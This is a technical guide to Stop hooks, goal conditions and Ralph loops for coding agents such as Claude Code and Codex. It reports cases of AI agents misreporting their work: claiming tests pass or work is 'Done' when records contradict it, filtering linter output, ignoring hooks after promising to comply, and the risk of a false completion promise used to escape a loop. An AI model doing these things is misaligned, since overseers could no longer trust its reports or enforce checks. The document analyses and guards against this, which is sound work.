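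A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, describes a similar result. Codex called components complete although nobody had tried them in the live system. Some tests with "integration" in their names used only mocks in place of the real components. This is one user's account, and it doesn't separate the effect of compaction from the agent's other mistakes. A script that ran those same tests would have done no better.

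### Whether the agent's last message can serve as the check

The simplest check would search `last_assistant_message` for a sentence such as "all tests pass". In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined how far such sentences can be trusted, using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public repositories. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record of the agent's work contradicted it or didn't support it.

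To estimate how common the problem is, they drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could. After they removed reports that were out of scope or too unclear to classify, 435 remained. One author compared each report with the commands and results that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

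In a separate sample of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, 235 (69.3%) overstated success by announcing finished work or working behaviour that the record didn't establish. The sample includes only challenged claims, so 69.3% isn't the share of all reports that overstate success. It may also be too high because users are more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that the agent's explanation of the cause is wrong.

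The 37.24% can include errors such as a wrong file count in a report on otherwise complete work, so it isn't the rate at which agents falsely say they are finished. The developers in SWE-chat had also chosen to publish their logs, and the labels cover only claims that the surviving records could settle. Still, a hook that accepts the agent's word would let through the most common kind of error among the challenged claims.

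Some of the cases also show how the other checks can miss errors. One agent ran a linter, filtered its output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported that everything was clean. The linter could print that line even when it had found problems, and a later run found a formatting error. An evaluator reading the transcript would have seen only the filtered line. In another case, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A hook that ran those tests would have let the turn end.

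Yang and colleagues also tested how well GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can find unfaithful claims when given each report and the steps before it. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught about 60% of them. A detector they built with the same model, which checks for the kinds of error found among the challenged claims, caught about 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The two procedures differed in several ways, so it's unclear which difference mattered. The task is also harder than `/goal`'s, because the model had to examine every claim in a report instead of one condition. Still, a strong model that had the evidence missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims when the request was general, which is a good reason to ask an evaluator about specific evidence.

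### Wording the condition

Anthropic recommends that a condition for `/goal` contain one measurable end state, a stated way to prove it, and any constraints on the way there. "Fix the tests" has none of these. It doesn't say which tests, the agent can support it with any passing run, and deleting a test arguably satisfies it. A better version for the bookkeeping library is:

```
/goal All 40 tests pass. After the last edit, run the whole suite with
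`python3 -m pytest -q` and show the line "40 passed". Then run
`git diff --stat a41c9e0 -- tests` and show that it prints nothing.
A run of selected tests does not count, and neither does a run with
skipped tests.
```

Each part of this condition puts evidence in the conversation that the evaluator can check. The words "after the last edit" rule out old results, and the comparison with the starting commit produces output that shows whether the agent edited the tests. This wording makes the check stricter, but the task could still be impossible if two tests contradict each other, so a complete condition would also need to say what the agent should do in that case.

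OpenAI recommends six parts for a Codex goal. For the same library they could be:

- **Outcome:** all 40 tests pass.
- **Verification surface,** meaning the evidence that proves the outcome: a full run of `pytest` after the last edit.
- **Constraints:** the test files stay as they are, and no test that passes now may fail later.
- **Boundaries,** meaning what the agent may use or change: only the library's own source files.
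- **Iteration policy:** after each run, note which tests still fail and what the last change did, then choose the next repair.
- **Blocked stop condition:** when the agent should give up, and what it should report.

The first three match Anthropic's advice. The boundaries and the iteration policy mainly affect how the agent works, but the notes the agent keeps between attempts also make the final audit easier.

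With a measurable outcome, the agent can also recognize when it shouldn't stop. OpenAI's example is a goal to get a checkout service's slower responses below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests still pass. Improving from 180 to 135 milliseconds is progress but doesn't meet the goal, and neither does reaching 110 with a failing test. A goal can also be too narrow or too broad. "Fix the failing checkout test" may keep the agent looking in the wrong place if the fault is in another package, while "improve the whole system" gives the agent nothing to check its work against.

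Open-ended searches are harder, because an agent can always report that it found nothing. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits recounts that its agent reported "no bugs found" more than once when searching heavily audited open-source projects. The team now treats that as an intermediate result and writes in the goal that it doesn't count as done. It also refers the agent to a file that defines a valid bug in the project, and gives each agent a single outcome to pursue. When one goal asked for both bugs and high test coverage, the agents pursued the two unevenly.

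The advice about "no bugs found" is risky if a project has no bugs of the kind described. The condition then needs another way to let the agent finish, or the agent has a strong incentive to report something harmless as a bug.

### Wording the reason

When a hook blocks, its reason may be the only new information the agent gets. Consider this one:

```
Not done. Keep going.
```

The agent has just written that the tests pass, and nothing in this text contradicts that. It may rerun `test_rounding`, see it pass and report success again. In *Use the Stop hook to drive Claude toward a terminal condition*, jakelin recommends returning the output of the failing check, because otherwise the agent can loop without getting closer to the goal.

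The bookkeeping script already returns the names of the failing tests. It would help the agent more if it included the errors and a next step:

```
The full test suite ran after your last edit and failed:
38 passed, 2 failed (pytest, exit code 1).

tests/test_import.py::test_empty_file
  IndexError: list index out of range
tests/test_format.py::test_thousands_separator
  AssertionError: assert '1000.00' == '1,000.00'

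Find out why these two tests fail. Repair the library, not the
tests, then run the whole suite again with `python3 -m pytest -q`.
```

The first line identifies which run produced the result. The error lines save the agent a test run, and the command at the end keeps it from rerunning only one test. The constraint is worth repeating because the agent receives the hook's reason after the user's request and could read it as replacing that request.

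To produce this text, the script's author would change `--tb=no` to `--tb=short`, which makes `pytest` print a short trace for each failure, and add the instructions to the `reason` string. The script keeps only the last 3,000 characters of the output. That is enough for two failures, but with thirty it would cut off the first ones, so the instructions shouldn't mention "the first failure".

The reason should only ask for a next step that the check's evidence supports. `pytest` can show that `format_amount(1000)` returned "1000.00", but not that the function is wrong. Telling the agent to "change `format_amount` to use a thousands separator" would lead it to break `test_plain_amount`, whereas telling it to "find out why" lets it discover that the tests contradict each other.

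With a prompt hook, the model writes the reason, so the hook's author has to ask for a useful one. The prompt could require a refusal to name the missing evidence and the command that would produce it. "No full run of `pytest` since the edit to `invoice.py`" is more useful than "the task seems incomplete" because it gives the agent something to do.

### The report that Claude Opus 4.7 ignored Stop hooks

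A clear reason doesn't guarantee that the agent acts on it. In *Tell HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread from 24 April, the developer LatencyKills complained that Claude Opus 4.7 routinely ignored Stop hooks. The developer's hook was meant to block whenever the agent had changed source files and run no tests afterwards, and the post said it had worked perfectly with earlier models. In classicpsy's *Ask HN*, a thread about Claude's stubbornness, LatencyKills recommends a hook of this kind and says it forces Claude to continue until the script passes.

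The published part of the script uses `cat` to print a JSON object with `decision` set to `"block"`. The reason begins "MANDATORY TESTING REQUIREMENT VIOLATED", lists three steps and ends by forbidding Claude to call the hook unnecessary. When asked why it kept ignoring the hooks, Claude apologised, said the hook was firing correctly and promised to follow it, but it ignored the hook again a few turns later.

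A hook can block by exiting with code 0 and returning a JSON decision. Anthropic documents this method, and the bookkeeping script uses it. One commenter objected that `cat` exits with code 0 and that a hook must exit with code 2 to block, but this is mistaken as a general rule.

**Invalid JSON.** Another commenter noticed the more serious problem that the reason in the post runs over several lines, and JSON doesn't allow a raw line break inside a string. Under Anthropic's current rules, Claude Code would fail to parse this output, show an error notice and let the turn end without passing the reason to the agent. But Claude's replies refer to the hook's test requirement and to an earlier claim that the hook was "firing incorrectly", which suggests that the text reached the model at least once. The developer may have reformatted the script for the post, or the version of Claude Code in use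 may have handled the output differently.

A third commenter suggested that Claude Code might deliver the hook's text in the same form as a tool result. Anthropic presumably trains Claude not to obey commands in tool results, since a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. Claude could then mistake a capitalised order from a hook for an attack. The guess is coherent, but the commenter offered no evidence of how Claude Code delivers the text.

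Opus 4.7 may have been more inclined than earlier models to defend its finished answer. Claude said that it had put "wrapping up" ahead of the hook's instructions, but this is weak evidence because a model can give a plausible account of its behaviour without having access to the cause. Another commenter also found that Opus disregarded hook responses, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet, a smaller Claude model, followed them. Nobody in the thread ran the same task with the same hook on two models.

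A member of the Claude Code team asked the developer to submit an affected session, but nobody posted a diagnosis in the thread's first hours. The thread shows that one experienced user repeatedly saw the agent stop without running the required tests, but we can't tell from it how often this happened, whether each block took effect, or whether the cause was the model, the harness or the script.

Several replies criticised the hostile wording, and one commenter proposed a factual message instead, stating that no tests had been run since the source changed and that the message would repeat until they were. This is closer to the reason for the bookkeeping library, though nobody in the thread tested whether it works better. The message will repeat only if the script checks again each time the agent tries to stop.

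As described, the developer's check accepted any test run after the last edit, although the reason also told Claude to fix every failure. An agent could have run the tests, seen them fail and stopped without being blocked again. The bookkeeping script avoids this by running the suite itself.

Anyone who suspects that an agent is ignoring a hook can first check whether the hook's output is valid:

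```
echo '{"permission_mode": "default"}' | python3 .claude/hooks/check_tests.py | jq .
```

`jq`, a command-line program for JSON, prints the object if it is valid and an error if it isn't, for example because a string contains a raw line break. It can also build the object in a shell script, as jakelin does, escaping line breaks and quotation marks automatically. In Python, `json.dumps` does this. If the output is valid and the debug log shows that Claude Code received it, the next step is to read the transcript after the block. An agent that tries to stop again without running a command has disregarded the reason, while one that runs the wrong command may have misunderstood it.

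## Ralph loops, which feed the same prompt back each time

A Ralph loop returns the original prompt every time, whereas the bookkeeping hook returns a reason that depends on which tests fail. The agent in a Ralph loop therefore has to work out from the project what is left to do. The user doesn't need to write a check, but the result depends heavily on the prompt and on the notes from earlier rounds. Huntley's shell loop starts a new agent for every round, while Anthropic's plugin keeps the same agent going.

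### Huntley's shell loop

The shell reads `PROMPT.md` from disk at the start of every round, so the operator can change the instructions while the loop runs. Huntley did this throughout his work on CURSED, adjusting the prompt when he saw a pattern of bad behaviour in the agent's output. For that reason, he doubts that others would get the same results by copying his prompt.

Each new agent relies on the record that earlier rounds leave in the project. For CURSED, this record had four parts:

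- The `specs` folder describes what the program should do. Huntley produced it in a long conversation with an agent before the loop started.
- `fix_plan.md` lists the remaining work in order of priority, along with bugs and other findings.
- `AGENT.md` explains how to build and run the project.
- The git history holds the changes, which the agent commits when the tests pass.

The prompt instructs the agent to study the specifications and the plan, choose the most important item, and search the code before changing anything. After the change, the agent runs the tests for that part, updates the plan and commits. Huntley insists on one item per round because he had about 170,000 tokens of context and found that results got worse as the agent used more of it. The specifications take up part of that context again in every round, which he admits is wasteful. He relaxes the rule when a project is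 going well, and in the prompt he published for CURSED he asks for ten items.

Starting each agent with an empty context also causes mistakes. The agent's text search can miss an existing function, and if the agent concludes that the function is missing, it writes a second version. A new agent can't tell whether a failing test still matters, so Huntley's prompt requires the agent to write down why each test exists.

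The plan sometimes became useless too. Huntley deleted it several times and ran the loop with a separate planning prompt, which had the agent compare the code with the specifications and write a new list. Some mornings the project no longer compiled, and he had to decide whether to discard the changes with `git reset --hard` or write new prompts to fix them.

### How the plugin turns a Stop hook into a loop

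Anthropic first published its plugin as `ralph-wiggum` and now calls it `ralph-loop`. To start a loop in the bookkeeping project, a user could type the following as a single line:

```
/ralph-loop "Make all 40 tests pass without editing them. When a full
run passes, output <promise>ALL 40 TESTS PASS</promise>."
--completion-promise "ALL 40 TESTS PASS" --max-iterations 10
```

The completion promise is a fixed phrase that the agent must output to end the loop. `--max-iterations` sets an iteration cap, a fixed maximum number of rounds. The command runs a setup script, which saves these settings and the prompt in a state file, `.claude/ralph-loop.local.md`:

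```
---
iteration: 1
max_iterations: 10
completion_promise: "ALL 40 TESTS PASS"
session_id: 7f3c
---
Make all 40 tests pass without editing them. When a full
run passes, output <promise>ALL 40 TESTS PASS</promise>.
```

The plugin's Stop hook is a shell script of 191 lines, which the developer osisdie, in *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*, takes apart piece by piece. Whenever an agent in the project tries to end its turn, the script goes through these steps:

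1. If there is no state file, the script exits with code 0 and the turn ends.
2. If the state file contains the ID of another session, the turn also ends. The hook runs in every session in the project, so without this comparison a loop in one terminal would keep an agent in another terminal from stopping.
3. If the count has reached the cap, the script deletes the state file and lets the turn end.
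4. The script finds the agent's last piece of text in the transcript and looks for the promise between `<promise>` tags. If it is there, the script deletes the state file and lets the turn end.
5. Otherwise, the script raises the count by one and blocks.

After the first round, it would print roughly this:

```json
{
  "decision": "block",
  "reason": "Make all 40 tests pass without editing them. [...]",
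  "systemMessage": "Ralph iteration 2 | To stop: output <promise>ALL 40 TESTS PASS</promise>"
}
```

The reason is the user's prompt. The script never runs `pytest`, so it would print the same object whether two tests failed or none did.

The count starts at 1, so a cap of 10 allows ten rounds with nine blocks between them. If a user sets neither option, there is no promise and the cap is 0, which the script treats as no cap. A user's bug report, *Ralph Loop has no completion condition*, describes a loop with these defaults that ran until someone cancelled it. The command to cancel a loop is `/cancel-ralph`.

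The reminder in `systemMessage` is for the user and may not reach the agent, so it is safer to put the promise and its tags in the prompt, as in the command above. The user may not find out why a loop ended, because the script's message naming the cap or the promise as the cause appears only in the debug log. Someone who comes back to a stopped session should look for the promise in the agent's last message and then run the tests.

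Anthropic counts 196,527 installs of the plugin, but far fewer people may run Ralph loops. One user, osisdie, got the plugin with Anthropic's plugin marketplace and noticed it only because its script lacked permission to run, which caused an error message after every reply.

### Three rounds with the bookkeeping library

Suppose the prompt in both forms tells the agent to run the whole test suite, fix one failing test without editing any tests, commit the fix if more tests pass than before, and stop. In the first round, the agent fixes the rounding. In the second, it chooses `test_thousands_separator` and changes `format_amount` to return "1,000.00". That test now passes but `test_plain_amount` fails, so the agent undoes the change and stops.

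| Start of round | Tests passing | Shell loop: what the new agent has | Plugin: what the same agent has |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 37 | The prompt and the project | The prompt and the project |
| 2 | 38 | The prompt, and a project with one new commit; it has to run the suite and read the code again | The prompt a second time, and everything it read and ran in round 1 |
| 3 | 38 | The same as in round 2, with no sign of the failed attempt | The prompt a third time, and the failed attempt with its test output |

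In round 3, the agent in the plugin can see that changing `format_amount` broke another test. It will probably turn to `test_empty_file` and fix the import function, which would bring the count to 39. The new agent in the shell loop finds two failing tests and no record of the attempt, because the agent in round 2 undid its edit without committing it. It may make the same change again, and so may the agents after it.

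A line in `PROMPT.md` can prevent this by telling the agent to record failed attempts in `fix_plan.md`. The third agent would then read that a thousands separator breaks `test_plain_amount`, and choose the other test. But it has to trust this note, whereas the agent in the plugin has the test output itself. Huntley's planning prompt warns that the plan may be incorrect.

A new agent also starts without the old one's mistaken conclusions. If the agent in round 1 had misread the import function and said it was correct, the plugin would keep that statement in the conversation. In the shell loop, the next agent wouldn't see the statement unless the first had written it into the plan.

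The plan should be in the same commits as the code, as in Huntley's prompt. `git reset --hard` restores only files that git tracks, so an untracked plan will still list the rounding as fixed after a reset has removed the fix.

### Why the completion promise is fragile

The plugin's script takes the text between the first pair of `<promise>` tags, tidies the spaces and line breaks, and compares the result with the saved phrase. Every letter has to match. With "ALL 40 TESTS PASS" as the promise, the code that osisdie prints would treat the following endings like this:

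| The agent's last message | Effect |
| :- | :- |
| `<promise>ALL 40 TESTS PASS</promise>` | The loop ends |
| `<promise>All 40 tests pass</promise>` | The loop continues |
| `The suite is green: ALL 40 TESTS PASS` | The loop continues |
| `I can't output <promise>ALL 40 TESTS PASS</promise> yet, because one test fails.` | The loop ends |

In the second and third cases the agent does unnecessary work. The fourth is worse, because the loop ends on a message in which the agent says it has not succeeded. The script ignores the text around the tags, so an agent can end the loop just by mentioning the promise. The hook can also miss a correct promise, because it searches the transcript, which may lack the newest message.

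osisdie attributes the literal comparison to the script's use of `=` instead of `==`. Inside Bash's double brackets, however, the two do the same thing, and the comparison is literal because the script puts the saved phrase in quotation marks. Anyone who adapts the script should keep those marks. Without them, a promise that contains `*` would match other text as well.

The hook checks only that the agent wrote the phrase, so an agent could end the loop with a false promise. *Ralph Loop Command*, the text that the plugin gives the agent at the start, therefore allows the agent to output the promise only when it is completely true, and forbids using it to escape the loop, even if the agent thinks it is stuck.

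The rule works better when the phrase is a statement that is either true or false, such as "ALL 40 TESTS PASS". The sample command on Anthropic's page uses "DONE", which an agent could take to mean that it has done all it can. An agent is more likely to miscopy a longer phrase, but that only adds another round, while a false "DONE" ends the loop with work unfinished.

Two of the bookkeeping library's tests contradict each other, so an agent that follows the rule can never output the promise. The plugin accepts only one phrase, so the agent can't use a second one to report that it is blocked, and the loop runs until it reaches the cap. Panaversity, which publishes courses on coding agents, calls the promise a success signal and warns against treating it as a safety mechanism.

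A Ralph loop can end based on checks rather than a promise. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026), a research system that turns public software projects into test programs for processor simulators, uses a Ralph loop to get each project to build. The loop can end once checks confirm that the program contains all the libraries it needs, runs without crashing, and completes the part of the computation that the researchers want to measure. The checks also set aside projects that the agent can't reduce to such a program.

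In the shell form, a user can get a similar effect for the bookkeeping library by replacing `while :` with the test command:

```
until python3 -m pytest -q; do cat PROMPT.md | claude -p; done
```

The shell runs the suite before each round and ends the loop when `pytest` exits with code 0. The user has to give the agent permission in advance to edit files and run commands, because nobody is there to approve them. This loop misses the same problems as any check that uses an exit code, and it would run forever on the two contradictory tests.

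### Same session or fresh context

Most of the published arguments favour a fresh context. Pocock's (2026) central claim in *Why the Anthropic Ralph plugin sucks (use a bash loop instead)* is that a model makes good decisions in the first 40% of its context window and increasingly poor ones after that. He describes a plugin session that is about 20% full after one round, 35% after two and 50% after three, so that every later round takes place in what he calls the "dumb zone".

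These figures illustrate Pocock's argument, and he reports no measurements to support them. How fast the window fills depends on the project. Three rounds on the small bookkeeping library would use little of it, but a single round on CURSED could fill it. Huntley recalls that early in the CURSED project, the compiler's error messages alone filled Claude's window, so he gave them to Gemini, Google's model, and asked for a repair plan.

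wiggum.sh, a tool that starts a new Claude Code agent for each round, comes with the promise that iteration 50 gets a context of the same quality as iteration 1. Its developers contrast this with an agent in the plugin that by iteration 20 is re-reading its full history. This overstates the difference, because Claude Code summarises older parts of a long session to free space. But a summary can leave out exactly the details of failed attempts that are the main reason to keep the session, so a long plugin run may end up with a crowded context and an incomplete memory.

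Other builders have moved in the same direction as Pocock. The Ralph recipes in GitHub's examples for its Copilot agent once kept all rounds in one session. By March 2026, a change called *Rewrite Ralph loop recipes* had given each round a fresh session in the recipes for all four programming languages and moved the shared record to a file, `IMPLEMENTATION_PLAN.md`.

Anthropic's case for the plugin is that Claude can use test failures and previous attempts to refine its work. This matters most when attempts take a long time to repeat. An agent looking for a fault that appears in one run out of twenty may need an hour to rule out a cause, and a two-line note may not give the next agent enough evidence that the cause was properly ruled out.

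A loop can keep the history or start fresh whether a hook or a shell runs it. OpenCode, another coding agent, has no Ralph plugin, so Panaversity gives OpenCode users a shell script that runs `opencode run --continue` and searches the output for the promise. The `--continue` option resumes the previous session, so this shell loop keeps the history. A Stop hook could instead start a fresh agent after a few rounds and pass it a summary.

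*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence about the effect of extra rounds. It tested coding agents on 112 long programming tasks whose parts depend on one another. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 28 tasks (25.00%) when an outer loop sent it back after it had stopped, compared with 19 (16.96%) without the loop. Codex with GPT-5.5 improved from 14.29% to 21.43%. An agent that gets more rounds also gets more time and tokens, so the gains don't show that one way of looping is better than another.

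Li and colleagues also looked at loops that renew the agent's context in different ways. In all of them, agents sometimes broke parts that had already worked. A fresh context therefore doesn't remove the need to run the whole suite each round. Huntley's instruction to test only the part just changed saves time, but it would have missed the damage to `test_plain_amount`.

The plugin is a sensible choice for a short repair in a small project, because a few rounds won't fill the context and the agent keeps its test results. A long list of separate items is better suited to the form that starts each round with a fresh context, provided the agent keeps good notes. Developers may not be setting up such notes consistently. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) found automated agent loops in 217 of 36,710 software repositories, but almost none of the 217 contained the state files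 that guides to the practice recommend. Some developers may keep such files outside git, and the count includes loops that start on a schedule or after a failed build as well as Ralph loops.

### What people report from real runs

Lulla and colleagues also reviewed practitioners' writing about agent loops and found that the large claims rest on self-reports and anecdotes. The accounts of Ralph loops are this kind of evidence, but some are specific enough to be useful.

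In August 2025, Dex used a Ralph loop to clean up a web interface that one of the company's engineers found hard to work in. Dex spent half an hour writing coding standards with Claude and another half hour revising them with the engineer. The prompt told the agent to make the code match the standards. Over six hours, the agent wrote a refactoring plan and worked through it. When Dex checked, the agent claimed to be finished. Dex doesn't give the number of rounds or the cost.

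The team's feedback was mostly positive, but nobody merged the result. Other changes to the code soon conflicted with it, and Dex concluded that rerunning the loop on the new code would be easier than resolving the conflicts. The team later switched to one round a night, which gave them one small change to review in the morning.

A second experiment that month went worse. Dex described a productivity app in half a page, had one loop write the specifications and another build the app, and read neither the specifications nor the code. "The output sucked," Dex writes, and the specifications were far from what Dex had wanted.

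The best-known run took place at a hackathon, where Dex and others left Claude Code agents running in shell loops overnight. According to *RepoMirror* (2026), a summary of the project, the agents ported six codebases, made about 1,100 commits and cost roughly $800 in total. The loops used an option that turns off all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Each agent kept notes in a folder called `.agent` and committed after every file it changed, so the commit count doesn't show how many rounds the loops ran.

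It is easy to confirm that six ports exist, but the summary's word "successfully" doesn't establish that they work as well as the originals. *simonsays*, the team's own description of its tool, lists a TypeScript version of the browser-automation library browser-use and a Python version of Vercel's AI toolkit. It also lists two projects that the agents built from a product's documentation. These are harder to check than ports because there is no original code to compare them with. The team says most of the agents kept going after finishing a port, writing extra tests or updating their to-do lists.

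CURSED took much longer. Dex reports that Huntley launched it in September 2025, after the loop had written it in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig, with a standard library and a compiler written in CURSED itself. Before the launch, Huntley described the repository as full of garbage and temporary files. He expects a Ralph loop guided by an experienced engineer to get a new project about 90% finished, and says he would never use one on an existing codebase.

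In *The Coming Loop*, the developer Armin Ronacher sets a different limit on when to use loops. He has used them successfully to port his template engine MiniJinja to Go, and he recommends them for performance experiments and security scans. In these jobs the agent either translates existing code, which makes the result easier to verify, or produces code that nobody intends to keep.

Ronacher has had little success using loops for code that has to last. He finds that models respond to a local failure by adding a local safeguard instead of making the failure impossible. In a loop, each round can add another safeguard. To fix `test_empty_file`, one agent might make the import function return an empty list, the next might add a check before every call to it, and a third might catch an error that can no longer occur. The tests would pass after the first change, and the other two would only make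 the code harder to understand.

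## Keeping a hook from blocking forever

The bookkeeping script blocks whenever `pytest` exits with a code other than 0, with no limit on how many times. This can cause an endless loop in three ways. The condition may never become true, as with the two tests of `format_amount` that contradict each other. The hook may be broken. For example, if the `python3` that runs it has no `pytest`, it blocks even when all 40 tests would pass. Or the agent may repeat that the tests pass and try to stop again without fixing anything.

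The exit code is 1 in all three cases, so the script can't use it to tell them apart. But between blocks, an agent with an impossible task often keeps running commands, while an agent that only replies runs none. The built-in limits in Claude Code and in Codex's goals depend on this difference.

### One retry with `stop_hook_active`

Anthropic recommends that scripts exit early if `stop_hook_active` is `true`, which means that a Stop hook has already made the agent continue:

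```python
if event.get("stop_hook_active"):
    sys.exit(0)
```

Placed near the top of the bookkeeping script, these lines would give the agent one retry per turn. The script first blocks the agent from stopping when two tests are failing. The agent repairs the import function and tries to stop again, and this time the script exits before it runs `pytest`. The turn ends with 39 tests passing, which is the best result the agent could honestly reach. But if the agent had repaired nothing, or had broken ten more tests, the script would still have let the turn end without warning the user.

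A better script runs the tests every time and changes only its response. On the second failure, it can let the turn end with a `systemMessage` that names the failing tests. Eternal's demonstration hook for Codex similarly blocks once and only shows a message on the second pass. One retry is enough for a forgotten step, such as running a formatter, but not for a job with a dozen failures.

EarlyTerms' *Stop Hook*, a glossary entry, describes the field as a guard against infinite loops. That is true only of scripts that read it.

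The field also doesn't identify which hook blocked. Suppose a project has a linter hook and a test hook, both with the early exit. When the agent first tries to stop, the tests pass but the linter hook blocks. The agent then breaks a test while tidying the code. At the second attempt, both hooks exit because `stop_hook_active` is `true`, so the test hook never blocks. A script that keeps its own count avoids this problem. Hooks for TeammateIdle and TaskCompleted also need their own count, because Anthropic doesn't list `stop_hook_active` among the fields they receive.

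### The cap of eight in Claude Code

Claude Code also has a built-in limit that requires no code in the hook. According to Anthropic, Stop hooks can make the agent continue up to eight times in a row, but the count resets to zero each time the agent calls a tool. If a hook blocks again after the eighth time, Claude Code lets the turn end and warns the user that the hook blocked too many times. The hook's own `pytest` run doesn't affect the count, because the harness starts it without a request from the model.

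The table follows two agents whose hook always blocks.

| Attempt to stop | Agent that only replies | Agent that reruns the tests before each reply |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Block, count 1 | Block, count 1 |
| 2 | Block, count 2 | The test run sets the count to 0; block, count 1 |
| 8 | Block, count 8 | Block, count 1 |
| 9 | Claude Code overrides the block and the turn ends | Block, count 1 |
| 50 | | Block, count 1 |

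The agent on the right may never reach the cap. The improved reason for the bookkeeping library ends with an instruction to run the whole suite again, and the count restarts each time the agent obeys. The cap therefore gives the least protection when the agent is cooperative and the task is impossible. It can also fail to stop a broken hook if the agent runs commands to look for the fault.

The reset does make sense for long repairs. A hook that sends an agent back twelve times for twelve separate failures is working properly, and a cap on total blocks would stop it too early. Users whose hooks need more than eight continuations without a tool call can raise the cap with the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_STOP_HOOK_BLOCK_CAP`. The cap also applies to hooks that return `additionalContext` instead of a block.

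In *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem*, an account of Stop hooks at the company OneOnMe, Mensch argues that raising the limit is almost never right. The only exceptions his team had seen were hooks that checked a slow remote system. For those, he recommends running the check in the background and letting the hook pass in the meantime, though the agent may have stopped by the time the result arrives.

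Matins (2026), a news brief about Claude Code, and the release tracker's page *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.143* both reproduce the release notes, which list the cap under version 2.1.143. Matins dates that version to 16 May 2026. Mensch instead dates the cap to version 2.1.147. Before the cap was added, a hook that kept blocking could loop forever.

It is less clear when the reset rule was introduced. According to the notes for 2.1.143, the turn ends after "8 consecutive blocks". They don't mention tool calls, so the reset was either left out of the notes or added in a later version. Advice from that spring can therefore mislead. For example, Mensch writes that the cap always lets the assistant end its turn, but under the current rule that is true only if the agent has stopped calling tools.

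### Limits in Codex and Cursor

Codex's first Stop hooks had a much stricter limit and could block only once in a row. Codex ignored a second consecutive block and warned that it was doing so to avoid an infinite loop. Eternal removed this limit in a change of 13 March 2026 and wrote in its description that hooks can now "loop forever if they'd like to". The change added no other cap, though later versions may have one.

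Since that change, Codex hook authors have had to use `stop_hook_active` or count retries themselves. In the test where a hook blocks two drafts and accepts the third, the field is `false` on the first attempt and `true` on the second and third, so a hook that should allow five retries has to store its own count.

Codex's goals have a separate limit. According to OpenAI, if a continuation turn makes no tool call, Codex suppresses the next automatic continuation to avoid looping. An agent that only replies therefore gets one automatic continuation, whereas a Stop hook in Claude Code allows eight. The limit doesn't affect an agent that reruns the same failing tests every turn, so its goal continues until the token budget runs out or something else stops it.

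Anthropic has made another of Claude Code's loops end more readily. The `/loop` command can let the agent schedule its own next wake-up. If the agent ended a turn without scheduling one, Claude Code used to add a fallback wake-up. According to the changelog from Anthropic (2026), since a release of 6 November Claude Code ends the loop instead, unless the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_LOOP_KEEPALIVE=1`.

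Cursor limits the number of automatic rounds, regardless of what the agent does in them. The limit is five per conversation, according to a reply in */ralph-loop running non-stop*, a thread on Cursor's forum. This ends a loop whatever its cause, but it also cuts off useful work after five rounds. Typing anything in the conversation, even a request to stop, resets the counter.

The user who started that thread had a community version of the Ralph plugin and couldn't stop its loop. Killing Cursor, restarting it and closing the chat didn't help, and the loop carried on in a new chat. The reply suggests that the user's messages had kept giving the loop five more rounds. That could explain why the loop continued in the old chat, but not in the new one. The plugin kept state files in `/tmp`, and restarting Cursor doesn't necessarily delete those, so the hook may have found them and resumed the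 loop.

The reply recommends stopping such a loop by typing `/cancel-ralph` in the active conversation, and doing any other work in a new one. To remove the plugin for good, the user deletes its entries from `.cursor/hooks.json`, deletes the files that match `/tmp/ralph-wiggum-*.json`, and restarts Cursor.

A Cursor hook can probably set a limit lower than five without storing anything. The sample input in another forum thread, *Stop hook followup_message not captured on Windows*, contains a `loop_count` field with the value 0. Judging by its name, the field counts the automatic rounds so far.

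### Detecting that nothing changes

The limits on Claude Code's Stop hooks and Codex's goals can fail to halt an agent that keeps testing code it no longer edits. A script can detect this by comparing the project with its state when the agent last tried to end its turn. The pseudocode below computes a hash of the edits since the starting commit and the names of the failing tests. A hash is a short code that changes if any of that text changes. If the hash stays the same for `k` rounds, the script lets the turn end.

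```
at each attempt to stop:
    run the whole test suite
    if it exits with code 0:
        let the turn end

    failing = sorted names of all tests that fail or raise errors
    diff    = edits since commit a41c9e0, including new files
    mark    = hash(diff + failing)

    if stop_hook_active is false or no state exists for this session:
        state.mark = none
        state.unchanged = 0

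    if mark == state.mark:
        state.unchanged += 1
    else:
        state.mark = mark
        state.unchanged = 0

    save the state under the session's ID
    if state.unchanged >= k:
        let the turn end; show the user the failing tests
    else:
        block; return the failing tests as the reason
```

With `k` set to 2, the bookkeeping library would go through four attempts:

| Attempt | What the agent did before it | Failing tests | Unchanged rounds | Answer |
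| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Repaired the rounding | `test_empty_file`, `test_thousands_separator` | 0 | Block |
| 2 | Repaired the import function | `test_thousands_separator` | 0 | Block |
| 3 | Reran the suite and explained the contradiction | `test_thousands_separator` | 1 | Block |
| 4 | Reran the suite and repeated the explanation | `test_thousands_separator` | 2 | The turn ends |

The agent called tools before every attempt, so Claude Code's cap would not have ended this run.

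The hash that the hook compares between rounds should cover the names of the failing tests, not the full output of `pytest`, which includes the running time. Otherwise a change from "0.41s" to "0.43s" would look like progress. The state file should be outside the project, or it will show up in the diff as a new file whose contents keep changing. Logs and caches cause the same problem unless git ignores them. The hook should also diff against a fixed commit, because a plain `git diff` becomes empty whenever the agent commits.

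The test can end a run too early when progress is slow. An agent tracking down an intermittent fault may spend several rounds running the program and ruling out causes. It edits nothing and the same test keeps failing, so with `k` at 2 the turn ends before the agent finds the cause. A higher `k` gives the agent more time. Including the agent's notes in the diff also helps, but then adding a single sentence to them counts as progress.

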